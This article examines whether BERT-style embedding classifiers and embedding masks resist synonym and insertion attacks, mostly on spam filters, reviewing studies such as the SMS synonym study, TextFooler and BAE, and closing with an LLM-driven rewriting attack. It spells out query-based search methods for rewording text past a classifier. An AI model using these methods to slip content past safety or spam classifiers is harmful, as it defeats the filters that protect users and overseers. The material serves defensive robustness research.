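# Text-embedding classifiers as a defence against synonym and insertion attacks, and whether masking the embeddings protects them

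## How embedding classifiers, rewriting attacks and masks work

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot. Someone whose text is blocked may reword it until the classifier changes its answer, as spammers have done for more than twenty years. One proposed remedy is to classify a text by its meaning instead of its individual words. A pretrained language model such as BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, turns the text into a vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier then sorts the vector into a class. Texts of similar meaning should get similar vectors, so swapping a word for a synonym should change the vector little. Some researchers also use a mask to set some of the 768 numbers to zero, hoping either to remove the numbers that an attacker can exploit or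 to hide which ones affect the result.

Whether the embedding helps is a separate question from whether the mask adds anything. Both are easier to answer by comparison with the older kind of filter that embeddings are supposed to improve on.

### A filter that counts words

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that needs only two collections of email, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. The filter uses how often a word occurs in each collection to compute the probability that a message containing that word is spam. For a new message, it takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines those probabilities, p1 to p15, as p1⋯p15 / (p1⋯p15 + (1 − p1)⋯(1 − p15)). It classifies the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

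One example is the message "Free quality investment guarantee". Graham published his filter's probabilities for all four words: 0.76 for "free" (in the follow-up essay *Better Bayesian Filtering*), 0.89 for "quality", 0.86 for "investment" and 0.98 for "guarantee". The arithmetic is easier to follow with logarithms. Each probability p becomes a weight, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the filter adds up the weights and compares the sum with a threshold, which is 2.20 for a probability of 0.9. The four words have weights of 1.15, 2.11, 1.79 and 3.72, which sum to 8.77, far above the threshold.

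Now suppose the spammer uses synonyms and writes "Free first-rate investment assurance", and neither new word occurs in the two piles. Graham's filter gives a word it has no entry for a spam probability of 0.4, because Graham reasoned that spam words tend to be familiar and an unfamiliar word is probably innocent. Each rare synonym therefore replaces a large positive weight with a slightly negative one (−0.41). The spammer could instead leave the offer unchanged and add "Sorry, quite difficult", three words that were common in Graham's legitimate mail and have weights of −2.41, −3.45 and −2.56.

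| Message | Sum of weights | Spam probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free quality investment guarantee | 8.77 | 0.9998 | blocked |
| Free first-rate investment assurance | 2.13 | 0.89 | delivered |
| Free quality investment guarantee. Sorry, quite difficult | 0.35 | 0.59 | delivered |

(Graham's real filter also counts words in the message headers, which are harder to disguise; the example leaves them out.)

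The second row is a synonym attack, in which the attacker replaces words with synonyms to change the classifier's output without changing how a reader would classify the text. The third is an insertion attack, which adds words or sentences that leave the original message intact. In their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) distinguish four kinds of change to a text: replacement, insertion, deletion and reordering. Replacement, which includes synonym attacks, is by far the most popular.

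Both attacks must preserve the text's meaning for a human reader. A spammer gains nothing from a rewrite that fools the classifier but turns the offer into nonsense. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) explicitly requires that a rewritten advertisement get past the filter and still advertise. This condition is hard to enforce. Attackers take synonyms from a thesaurus, from nearby words in a space of word vectors, or from a language model's predictions of what could fill the gap. According to Roth and colleagues, thesaurus synonyms often have the wrong sense for the sentence, and the neighbours in ordinary word vectors include opposites such as "fast" and "slow".

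Their insertions also show that the weakness is not limited to classifiers that use word counts. They attacked a neural network that processed text character by character and sorted encyclopedia entries by topic. Adding the word "historic" to an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the network's prediction from "company" (99.7% confidence) to "building" (88.6% confidence).

### From tokens to a score

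An embedding classifier first cuts the same message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, so it usually splits a rare word into familiar pieces instead of treating it as unknown. It also puts a special classification token in front of every text.

The encoder, here BERT, then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, twelve in the base version. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. The output is one vector of 768 numbers per token, and the vector for "guarantee" after "investment" differs from the one for "guarantee" in a sentence about washing machines.

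The classifier needs one vector for the whole text. Usually it takes either the output at the special first token or the average of all the token outputs. Call the result e. The last step is the head, a small classifier that its builder trains on the embeddings of labelled examples while the encoder stays fixed. If the head is a logistic regression, it computes

s = w·e + b

where w is a list of 768 learned weights, w·e means "multiply each number in e by its weight and add up the results", and b is a constant. If s exceeds a threshold, normally zero, the answer is "spam". Other heads work differently. A random forest, for example, lets many decision trees vote, but it too ends in a score and a cutoff.

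In a simplified example with invented values and an embedding of three numbers instead of 768, the message might have e = (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and the head w = (3, −1, −2) with b = −1. Then s = 2.7 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 2.3, so the classifier blocks the message. The version with synonyms might have the embedding (0.8, 0.3, −0.3), which gives a score of 1.7, so the classifier blocks it too.

This head has the same form as the word filter, a list of weights and a threshold, but its weights multiply the 768 numbers in the embedding. A spammer can change the word filter's inputs one at a time. For example, deleting "guarantee" removes 3.72 from the score and changes no other input. But each number in the embedding depends on every word of the text, so the spammer cannot directly lower just one.

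### Why a synonym and an insertion are different problems

Replacing a word with a synonym will probably change an embedding only slightly. The word filter failed because "assurance" was missing from its 8,000 emails. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of text, mostly by predicting hidden words from their surroundings, which pushes words that fit the same surroundings towards similar vectors. The unchanged words also help, because "free" and "investment" still affect every token's output.

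Words that fit the same contexts can still differ in meaning. "Excellent" and "terrible" both complete "the food was", but a sentiment classifier needs to tell them apart. Plain BERT also doesn't reliably place similar sentences close together. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared the closeness of sentence vectors with human similarity ratings on seven datasets, using a scale where 100 means the rankings agree perfectly. BERT's first-token vector scored 29, and the average of its token vectors scored 55. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 61.

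With a logistic regression head, both versions of the same BERT vectors averaged about 85% accuracy on seven classification tasks, against 82% for GloVe. Reimers and Gurevych explain the contrast with the cosine-similarity results by noting that cosine similarity, their measure of closeness, treats all dimensions equally, while logistic regression can give some dimensions more influence than others. A head can therefore be accurate on ordinary text even if similar texts do not lie close together, so good accuracy is no evidence for the closeness that the defence relies on. A synonym may also move the embedding a long way without doing harm, if it moves it in directions to which the head gives little weight. The effect on the classifier depends on the change in score, w·(e′ − e), where e′ is the embedding of the rewritten text.

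Encoders can also learn closeness directly. Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT further on pairs and triplets of sentences. In the triplet version, a is a sentence, p a related one and n an unrelated one, and training reduces

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

where ‖a − p‖ is the distance between the embeddings of a and p. The quantity reaches zero only when the related sentence is closer than the unrelated one by at least 1. Their main model, which they trained on sentence pairs labelled as entailing, contradicting or neutral, raised the agreement with human ratings to 75. This makes the argument for synonyms a good deal stronger, though it remains an argument about typical sentence pairs. A spammer picks the untypical ones.

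The argument from meaning does not cover insertions. "Free quality investment guarantee. Sorry, quite difficult" contains the original message and additional text, so its meaning is different, and an encoder that represents the whole text faithfully should give it a different vector.

With averaging, one can estimate how much the extra words dilute the message. Suppose the original has n tokens and score s, the attacker adds k tokens that would score r on their own, and the token outputs do not affect one another. Then the new score is

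(n·s + k·r) / (n + k)

If r is negative, adding enough text always brings the total below zero. With n = 4, s = 2.3 and r = −2, five tokens are enough. This is only a rough guide for BERT, where the outputs affect one another through attention, and it does not apply to the first-token vector. Still, it suggests that a longer insertion is a stronger attack, whereas a synonym attack is limited by the number of words it can replace.

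Ignoring the added words doesn't always work either, because additions sometimes change the right answer. Putting "My bank warns about messages like this one" in front of the offer turns spam into a helpful email. A spam filter needs a rule closer to "block the message if any part of it is a sales pitch", but it is hard to check individual parts using a single vector for the whole text.

### What the attacker knows

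How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker can find out. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the classifier, including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit texts and observe the answers. Some black-box attackers get a confidence score with each answer, so they can see whether a change helped a little, while others get only the label. Gray-box attackers know some of the classifier's components. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box attacker, who has neither knowledge nor access.

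A no-box attacker can still train a substitute classifier, find rewrites that fool it and try them on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works because classifiers for the same task tend to make related mistakes. For embedding classifiers, the gray-box case is probably the most realistic. Anyone can download BERT, so the attacker may well have the encoder and lack only the head and the mask, if there is one.

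In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two word filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes (a close relative of Graham's method) and one using logistic regression. They then asked how many well-chosen words an attacker would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through. The attacker could see only the labels the filters assigned.

| Queries to the filter | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression |
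|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,100 and 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 and 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The logistic regression filtered ordinary mail better, missing 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But it was easier to beat for an attacker who could query it, because it gave a few words very large weights. Accuracy on unaltered text is therefore a poor guide to which classifier will resist attack. Logistic regression is also often used as the classifier head on top of an embedding.

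### How to count successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right. This measure is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. For example, if 87 of 100 messages are legitimate, a filter that delivers everything is 87% accurate but catches no spam. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of spam caught and the share of legitimate mail delivered, so the same filter scores 50%.

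Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturns. If clean accuracy is 95% and accuracy under attack is 38%, the attack has overturned 57 of every 95 correct answers, a success rate of 60%. Converting one measure into the other requires the clean accuracy.

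None of these numbers means much without knowing how the test was run. In a fixed test, researchers rewrite the texts without consulting the classifier, for example by replacing random words, and count the errors. An attacker who can query the classifier can keep trying rewrites until one gets past it. Suppose each permitted rewrite of a message has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, independently of the others. A fixed test with one rewrite per message would report 99% accuracy, but an attacker who tries 300 rewrites would get the message through 95% of the time.

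In an adaptive attack, the designer knows how the defence works and aims at it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider results against non-adaptive attacks of very limited use. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past several defences for language models, concludes that nobody should call a defence robust based on static benchmarks. That seems right for claims about security. A static benchmark can still show with little effort that a defence fails, and it is a fair way to test accidental rewording, where nobody is searching for the worst case.

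### Three things called masking

A coordinate mask acts on the finished embedding. It is a list m of 768 zeros and ones, or sometimes of weights between them, which the classifier multiplies into e number by number before the head computes its score:

s = w·(m ⊙ e) + b

The symbol ⊙ stands for the number-by-number product. In the three-number example, the mask (1, 1, 0) sets the third coordinate to zero and changes the message's score from 2.3 to 1.5. A builder can choose the mask from data, for instance by dropping the coordinates that synonyms change most (a learned mask), or draw it at random and keep it from the attacker (a secret mask). Either kind of mask is applied after the encoder has computed the embedding.

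In word masking, the defender hides some words before the text is encoded and classifies what remains, often choosing the words at random and repeating the process several times. If an attacker's synonym is hidden in one copy of the text, it has no influence on how that copy is classified. Hiding one word can change all 768 numbers in the embedding, because every token affects every other inside the encoder.

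BERT's own training uses masking to teach the model to predict tokens, not to defend it against attacks. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. This training finishes before anyone builds a classifier on the model. It matters in practice for word masking only because BERT was trained on many texts containing the mask symbol, so a text in which a defender has hidden words with that symbol is not entirely unlike the training data.

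### Kerckhoffs's principle and a test for masks

A secret mask raises an old question from cryptography about whether security should depend on hiding the method. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs included in his rules for military ciphers that a cipher should remain secure if it falls into enemy hands. Petitcolas, who put the original article online, explains that designers should assume the opponent knows the method and rely on the choice of key for security. The opposite approach, security through obscurity, protects only while the attacker does not know how the defence works.

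Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers, arguing that a defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for every query can qualify. A fixed random vector added to the classifier's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A secret coordinate mask is easy enough to replace, since the builder draws a new one and retrains a small head. It is less clear whether an attacker can extract the mask, or needs to. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) defend image classifiers with a secret key in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, but concede that an attacker who sees the output of the secret step can easily discover the key.

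Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, partly so that spammers could not tune one message to beat every filter. Giving each user a different secret mask might have a similar effect, and raising the cost of an attack matters when the attacker is running a business. But this benefit would come from the masks varying between users and the attacker not knowing them, so a fair test has to separate it from any improvement in the classifier itself.

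An attack can also fail even though the classifier is not robust. Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of the rewrites that fool the classifier, so an attacker who searches differently may still find them. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking, though it need not involve a mask. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also argues that if two classifiers are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

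A mask gives real protection if the masked classifier, attacked by someone who knows the mask, does better than an equally well trained classifier without one. Both classifiers should have the same encoder, training data and care in tuning, and should be tested with the same permitted rewrites and attack budget, with the attack adapted to each. Training both equally well matters as much as the attacker's knowledge, because a mask can easily look good beside an untuned head. Balanced accuracy on unattacked text also has to stay comparable, because a classifier that calls everything spam is impossible to evade. If the masked classifier does better only while the mask stays hidden, the protection comes from secrecy and ends once an attacker learns the mask.

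## Tests on messages rewritten in advance

The most direct test of whether embeddings help against synonyms is Rojas–Galeano (2021), *Using BERT Encoding to Tackle the Mad-lib Attack in SMS Spam Detection*, which replaced random words in text messages with synonyms and compared a classifier that used embeddings with two that counted words. The embedding classifier lost just over one percentage point of balanced accuracy, while the word-count classifiers did barely better than chance. The embedding result is sound within its limits, but the word-count result isn't evidence about synonyms, because those classifiers had already failed before any words were replaced. Later studies make a better comparison, and their results are less favourable to embeddings.

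### The SMS synonym study

The dataset is a public collection of 5,574 text messages, 747 of them spam, averaging 14.5 words each. Rojas–Galeano used 60% of the messages for training, 20% for an ordinary test and 20%, the hold-out split, for the attack. Rojas–Galeano converted each message into a vector in three ways: by counting its words, by TF-IDF (a word count that gives less weight to words found in many messages), and by an embedding of 768 numbers. The word-count vectors covered only 768 words, to match the length of the embedding.

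Rojas–Galeano calls the encoder BERT, but the appendix gives its full name as *xlm-r-bert-base-nli-stsb-mean-tokens*, which Hugging Face lists as a sentence-similarity model based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. It belongs to the Sentence-BERT family, whose extra training gives sentences of similar meaning similar embeddings. The argument about synonyms is strongest for this kind of encoder, so plain BERT might do worse.

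Rojas–Galeano kept the encoder fixed and trained several heads on its output. For the attack he chose the linear support vector machine (SVM), which did well with all three kinds of vector. Like logistic regression, it uses a list of weights and a threshold, but it is trained to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible. Over 30 repetitions of the ordinary test, its balanced accuracy averaged 96.3% with embeddings, 93.8% with word counts and 94.0% with TF-IDF.

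The attack took synonyms from an online dictionary and tried to replace either five or ten random words in each message. Many words had no synonym in the list, so it replaced an average of only 1.82 words when it tried five and 3.34 when it tried ten, about an eighth and a quarter of a typical message. The hold-out split has about 149 spam and 965 legitimate messages, so the published percentages for the embedding classifier can be converted into approximate counts.

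| Words replaced, on average | Balanced accuracy | Spam caught, of 149 | False alarms, of 965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 141 | 11 |
| 1.82 | 96.2% | 141 | 18 |
| 3.34 | 95.2% | 139 | 25 |

The heavier attack got about two more spam messages through, which is less than the usual variation between repetitions. The main harm was that false alarms more than doubled, which lowered precision (the share of flagged messages that are spam) from 92.8% to 84.8%.

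Those extra false alarms came from legitimate messages, which the experiment had also rewritten. A spammer doesn't edit other people's messages, so the column of caught spam matters more for security. The false alarms do matter for people who write unusually, although the rewrites imitate their writing poorly. One friendly greeting became "good day my darling have a great ampere victorious today", where "ampere" replaced a fragment of the code for an ampersand. The published examples have lost their punctuation, which may also have confused the classifier.

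The attack was crude, which helped the defence. In one spam message it changed "Digital Camera" to "digital-analog converter cartridge" but left "call" and the phone number after it unchanged. A spammer would replace the words that mark the message as spam and try to keep the offer understandable. Rojas–Galeano also left the insertion of innocent words to future work, so the study covers only synonym substitution, the attack that embeddings should handle best.

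### Why the comparison with word counts fails

On the hold-out split, with no words replaced, the SVM's balanced accuracy was 54.9% with word counts and 50.0%, the level of chance, with TF-IDF. After 3.34 replacements, the scores were 55.2% and 50.0%. The synonyms did not measurably lower accuracy because it was already at or near chance.

Rojas-Galeano calls the early drop "curious" and attributes it to "out-of-sample terms", meaning words that did not occur in the training messages. But the same method scored about 94% in the ordinary test, where the messages were also new to the classifier. Those messages came at random from the same collection, so they should contain about as many unfamiliar words.

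Unfamiliar words are also unlikely to explain the increase in false alarms. With word counts, the SVM raised about 10 false alarms on the ordinary test and about 115 on the hold-out split. An unfamiliar word has no place in the word-count vector, so it adds nothing to the spam score.

A programming error would fit better. The program may have built a new word list from the hold-out messages. The fortieth number in the vector could then count "free" in training and "tomorrow" in the hold-out split, and the SVM would apply its weights to the wrong words. Embeddings would not be affected, because their 768 coordinates come from the encoder and don't depend on which messages are in the split. This is a guess that only the original code could confirm. Whatever the cause, the study gives no usable estimate of how much better embeddings resist synonyms than word counts do.

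### A comparison that works better

Salman, Ikram and Kaafar (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of SMS Scam Detection Systems*, compared many more classifiers on more than 53,000 English text messages, 27% of them spam. For the attacks, they altered 225 spam messages in six ways, three of which are most relevant here. The first paraphrased messages with the commercial rewriting tool QuillBot and also replaced typical spam words with synonyms, using a list of the 200 most frequent spam keywords. The second, a milder attack, deleted, swapped or replaced random words, or added synonyms. The third put spaces inside the spam words, as in "p a y m e n t".

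The table gives, for some of the classifiers, the share of the 225 messages each one caught. Word2Vec, like GloVe, gives each word one fixed vector, and RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more training.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Random word edits | Spaced letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with SVM | 80.9% | 51.1% | 79.1% | 28.4% |
| GloVe with SVM | 79.6% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 2.2% |
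| Word2Vec with SVM | 83.1% | 76.0% | 83.1% | 11.6% |
| BERT | 89.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% | 24.9% |
| RoBERTa | 92.9% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 51.6% |

Paraphrasing got another 67 messages past the TF-IDF classifier, 27 past BERT, 22 past GloVe and 16 past Word2Vec. This is decent evidence that vectors trained on large amounts of text help against synonyms, but weaker evidence for BERT in particular, because GloVe and Word2Vec let through fewer extra messages. BERT caught the most paraphrased spam of the four, but it had also caught the most spam before paraphrasing. Much of the protection seems to come from giving similar words similar vectors, which GloVe and Word2Vec already did before BERT.

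Random edits lowered BERT's score by 1.4 percentage points, the same as the drop in the share of spam caught in the SMS synonym study. The paraphrases lowered it by 12 points. They targeted the spam words, which probably explains part of the difference, but QuillBot also restructured the sentences, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the targeting.

Putting spaces between letters did far more damage. A reader still recognises "p a y m e n t", but the tokenizer passes the encoder seven separate letters. The encoder can give messages with similar meanings similar embeddings only if it can recover those meanings, and spammers have no reason to limit themselves to dictionary words.

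A serious weakness of these numbers is that the 225 messages are all spam, so a classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score. An SVM trained only on spam, using sequences of three words, caught 66% of the unaltered messages and 96% after random changes to their letters, but on the ordinary test it had flagged nearly all the legitimate messages (9,899 of 10,020).

The detection rates before rewriting also differ more than they should between two random samples of the same spam. BERT caught 67% of the spam in the ordinary test but 90% of the 225 messages, while an LSTM, another neural network, caught 96% and 75%. Salman and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for the ordinary test, then drew the 225 messages "from all over the dataset", so some of them may have been in the training data. If so, the classifiers may have memorised the originals, which would exaggerate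 the effect of rewriting. Comparing rows is more informative than looking at any single number, but it also calls for some caution.

It is also unclear whether BERT stayed fixed in this study or was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on the spam data changes the encoder's weights as well as the head's. The encoder can then learn to rely on particular spam words, so its results may not apply to a small head on fixed embeddings. Of the studies in this section, only the SMS synonym study clearly tested fixed embeddings.

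The same research group later extended the evaluation to commercial spam-filtering apps and services. According to the summary in *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), paraphrasing and insertion both worked against all the models, apps and services, and classifiers trained on older messages did much worse on new spam. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that training on altered messages protects well against similar alterations but much less against other kinds, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. A good result on one list of rewritten messages is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will do on another.

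### Synonyms and added sentences in email

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) were more careful in choosing which words to replace. They gave an LSTM spam filter one word at a time and recorded how strongly it associated each word with spam. Then they replaced high-scoring words in spam and low-scoring words in legitimate mail with synonyms, and ran the altered emails through six filters. Five were neural networks they had trained from scratch, and the sixth was DistilBERT, a smaller pretrained version of BERT. This is still a fixed test for DistilBERT, because they chose the words using the LSTM's scores.

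DistilBERT, the only pretrained filter of the six, lost the most accuracy on about 6,700 emails, falling from 97.3% to 93.8%. The other five lost between 0.6 and 2.2 points. With two other ways of choosing words, DistilBERT lost 2.4 points, the largest loss among the six, and 3.9 points, the second-largest. If pretraining made a classifier insensitive to synonyms, one would expect DistilBERT to have lost less than the others.

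Hotoğlu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "the" from all the emails, and reduced the remaining words to their basic forms. This may have put DistilBERT at a disadvantage by removing useful context, since it had been trained on ordinary sentences. The researchers also note that many of the selected words had no synonym, but they don't report how many words were actually replaced, so it is hard to compare the strength of this attack with that of the others.

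Pretraining helped with entirely new messages. On 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by the language model GPT-3.5, DistilBERT was right 71% of the time, while the other five filters scored between 32% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It seems quite possible for an encoder to generalise better to new messages and still be easier to fool when someone edits a message it would have caught.

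Hotoğlu and colleagues also added a legitimate-looking sentence to each spam email, which reduced DistilBERT's accuracy to 92.2%. Spam makes up about half the test set, so if DistilBERT classified the unaltered legitimate emails as before, the added sentence got roughly one in ten spam emails past the filter. This estimate uses accuracy because the published tables label missed spam and false alarms inconsistently, which makes a more exact count unreliable.

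### Magic words and a filter that stops reading

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) asked whether it matters where the added text goes. They fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2 on two email collections. Enron contains business mail from the energy company of that name, and LingSpam contains mail from a mailing list for linguists.

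To find good words to insert, Tang and Li trained an SVM on TF-IDF vectors and altered the vectors of spam emails until the SVM classified them as legitimate. They kept the words whose values had changed most and that occurred only in legitimate mail. These "magic words" differed by collection, with 11 for Enron, including "kaminski" and "enrononline", and 23 for LingSpam, including "phonetic" and "workshop". They inserted the words either as a bare list or within sentences, without querying BERT or GPT-2. The table shows the share of spam that got past BERT after two rounds of training.

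| Position of the added text | Enron, words | Enron, sentence | LingSpam, words | LingSpam, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 34.5% | 37.7% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| After the second sentence | 16.9% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 10.3% |
| After the third sentence | 13.1% | 5.0% | 12.2% | 20.6% |
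| At the end | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

Tang and Li attribute the pattern to the way language models use earlier text to interpret what follows, but their setup suggests a simpler explanation. The filters read only the first 32 tokens of each email. The sentence for Enron has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, which makes at least 34 tokens. When it comes first, it fills the whole input and none of the spam reaches the filter, so "legitimate" is a reasonable answer. At the end of a longer email, the same sentence falls outside the first 32 tokens and has no effect.

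The results for the middle positions combine two effects. The added text supplies words typical of legitimate mail, and it pushes some of the spam past the part of the email that the filter reads. A control with neutral text of the same length would help to separate these effects, as would a filter that reads more of the email (BERT can process 512 tokens). Without such a control, the experiment can't show whether the magic words worked better than any other harmless text, or whether the position of an insertion matters to an encoder that reads the whole message.

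The attack would still work on a real filter with the same limit on how much text it reads, and the spammer would need only a long enough harmless opening, without any magic words. Synonym attacks don't expose this weakness because replacing words one for one leaves most of the message where it was. The defender can remove this weakness by having the filter read further or classify long emails in pieces.

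Tang and Li also tested the filters on unaltered messages from a different source. BERT trained on Enron emails flagged 80% of the legitimate messages in an SMS collection, compared with 1% of the legitimate emails in its own test set. Moving a filter to another kind of message can do more harm than any of the synonym attacks above.

### What a fixed test can establish

Tests on messages rewritten in advance can expose a weak filter without a more sophisticated attack. For example, a word-count filter has a problem if ordinary paraphrases get nearly half of the spam past it. These tests are also a reasonable way to compare classifiers under the same edits, provided that they include legitimate messages and that none of the original messages were in the training data.

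In the SMS synonym study, the heavier attack reduced the share of spam caught from 94.4% to 93.0%, so about 1.5% of the messages that the classifier had been catching got through. Because this average comes from one rewrite per message, it doesn't show how much more spam would get through with repeated attempts. If every rewrite of every message has the same small chance of escaping, a spammer who keeps trying will eventually get almost any message through. If instead a few borderline messages escape easily and the rest never do, further attempts will hardly help.

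A spammer also needs only one wording that gets past the classifier, which can then go to a million phones. A useful test would therefore show whether such a wording exists and how much work it takes to find, which requires an attack that repeatedly queries the classifier.

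## Attacks that search for a rewrite the classifier gets wrong

An attacker can query a classifier repeatedly to search for a wording of a message that gets past it. Against BERT classifiers, a few hundred to a few thousand attempts are usually enough. One well-known attack cut accuracy from around 90% to below 20%. But many of the rewritten texts lose their original meaning, and attacks that strictly require rewrites to preserve it succeed on only about 5% to 14% of texts.

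### How the search works

A ten-word message with 50 possible substitutes for each word has about 10¹⁷ versions, too many to try. Most attacks therefore change one word at a time and keep each change that helps. To decide which word to change first, the attacker deletes each word in turn and notes how far the classifier's score falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "Free quality investment guarantee" a spam probability of 0.95. Removing "guarantee" lowers the probability to 0.70, removing "investment" lowers it to 0.80, and removing either of the other two words has less effect. The attacker therefore starts with "guarantee". Replacing it with "warranty" gives 0.75 and with "assurance" 0.65, so the attacker keeps "assurance" and moves on to "investment". Replacing that with "funding" lowers the probability to 0.45, the classifier labels the message legitimate, and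 the search stops. Throughout the search, the attacker discards any substitute that an automatic filter rates as too different in meaning.

Insertion attacks can work the same way, except that the attacker puts new words next to the important ones instead of replacing them. Either kind of search is harder if the classifier returns only a label, because the attacker can't tell that "assurance" brought the text closer to being misclassified.

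### TextFooler and BAE

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built as a simple baseline in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. For each important word, it takes up to 50 neighbours from word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It keeps only neighbours that are the same part of speech as the original word. It then compares the sentence before and after each change using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector, and drops changes that score below a similarity threshold. If several substitutes flip the classifier's answer, it picks the one with the highest similarity score.

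Jin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five datasets and attacked 1,000 texts from each.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
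| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler changed about three words in each of the one-sentence reviews, which average 20 words. The SMS spam study replaced about as many words with random synonyms, and this hardly affected the amount of spam caught, so the choice of words seems to matter far more than their number.

Jin and colleagues also attacked two older kinds of neural network that used GloVe vectors. BERT was more accurate under attack than both on all five datasets. On IMDB, for example, BERT's accuracy fell to 13.6%, and the other two fell to 0.0% and 0.3%. Pretraining therefore helps a little against search attacks, but not enough to make the classifier usable.

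TextFooler's substitutes often don't fit the sentence because it looks them up without regard to context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead uses BERT to propose words. It hides a word, or opens a gap beside it, and BERT predicts what could go there. BAE takes the 50 most likely predictions. These can reverse the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was ___", so BAE removes any that lower the sentence's similarity to the original below 0.8. A replacement must also have the same part of speech as the word it replaces.

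The table gives the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT classifier under four versions of the attack. The "either" version may replace a word or insert one beside it, and the "both" version does one and then the other.

| Dataset | Clean | Replace only | Insert only | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (reviews) | 96.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 95.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
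| IMDB (reviews) | 85.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR (reviews) | 85.3% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| MPQA (positive or negative opinion) | 90.7% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 97.0% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 97.6% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

Insertion did more damage than replacement on all seven datasets. This fits the argument that giving similar meanings similar embeddings does not protect against added words. The comparison isn't like for like, though, because insertions did not have to match a part of speech. They also leave every original word in place, so they score higher on sentence similarity (0.92 against 0.77 on Amazon), and the filter probably rejected fewer of them.

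The insertions were also not always harmless. BAE changed the review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT then classified it as negative, although two of the three new words are compliments. This is plainly an error by the classifier, but "film platform" is odd, and a word inserted in the middle of a sentence can change its meaning in a way that a separate sentence at the end usually does not.

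### Language models that write the attack

TextFooler and BAE are now mainly of historical interest, because a language model can rewrite a whole message fluently. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, automated this rewriting with several copies of a language model in different roles. One copy explains why the target classifier caught the message, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the rewrite fails, the explanation of the failure goes into the next attempt, for up to eight rounds. A simpler method leaves out the first two roles. Both methods need only the classifier's label, not its confidence score.

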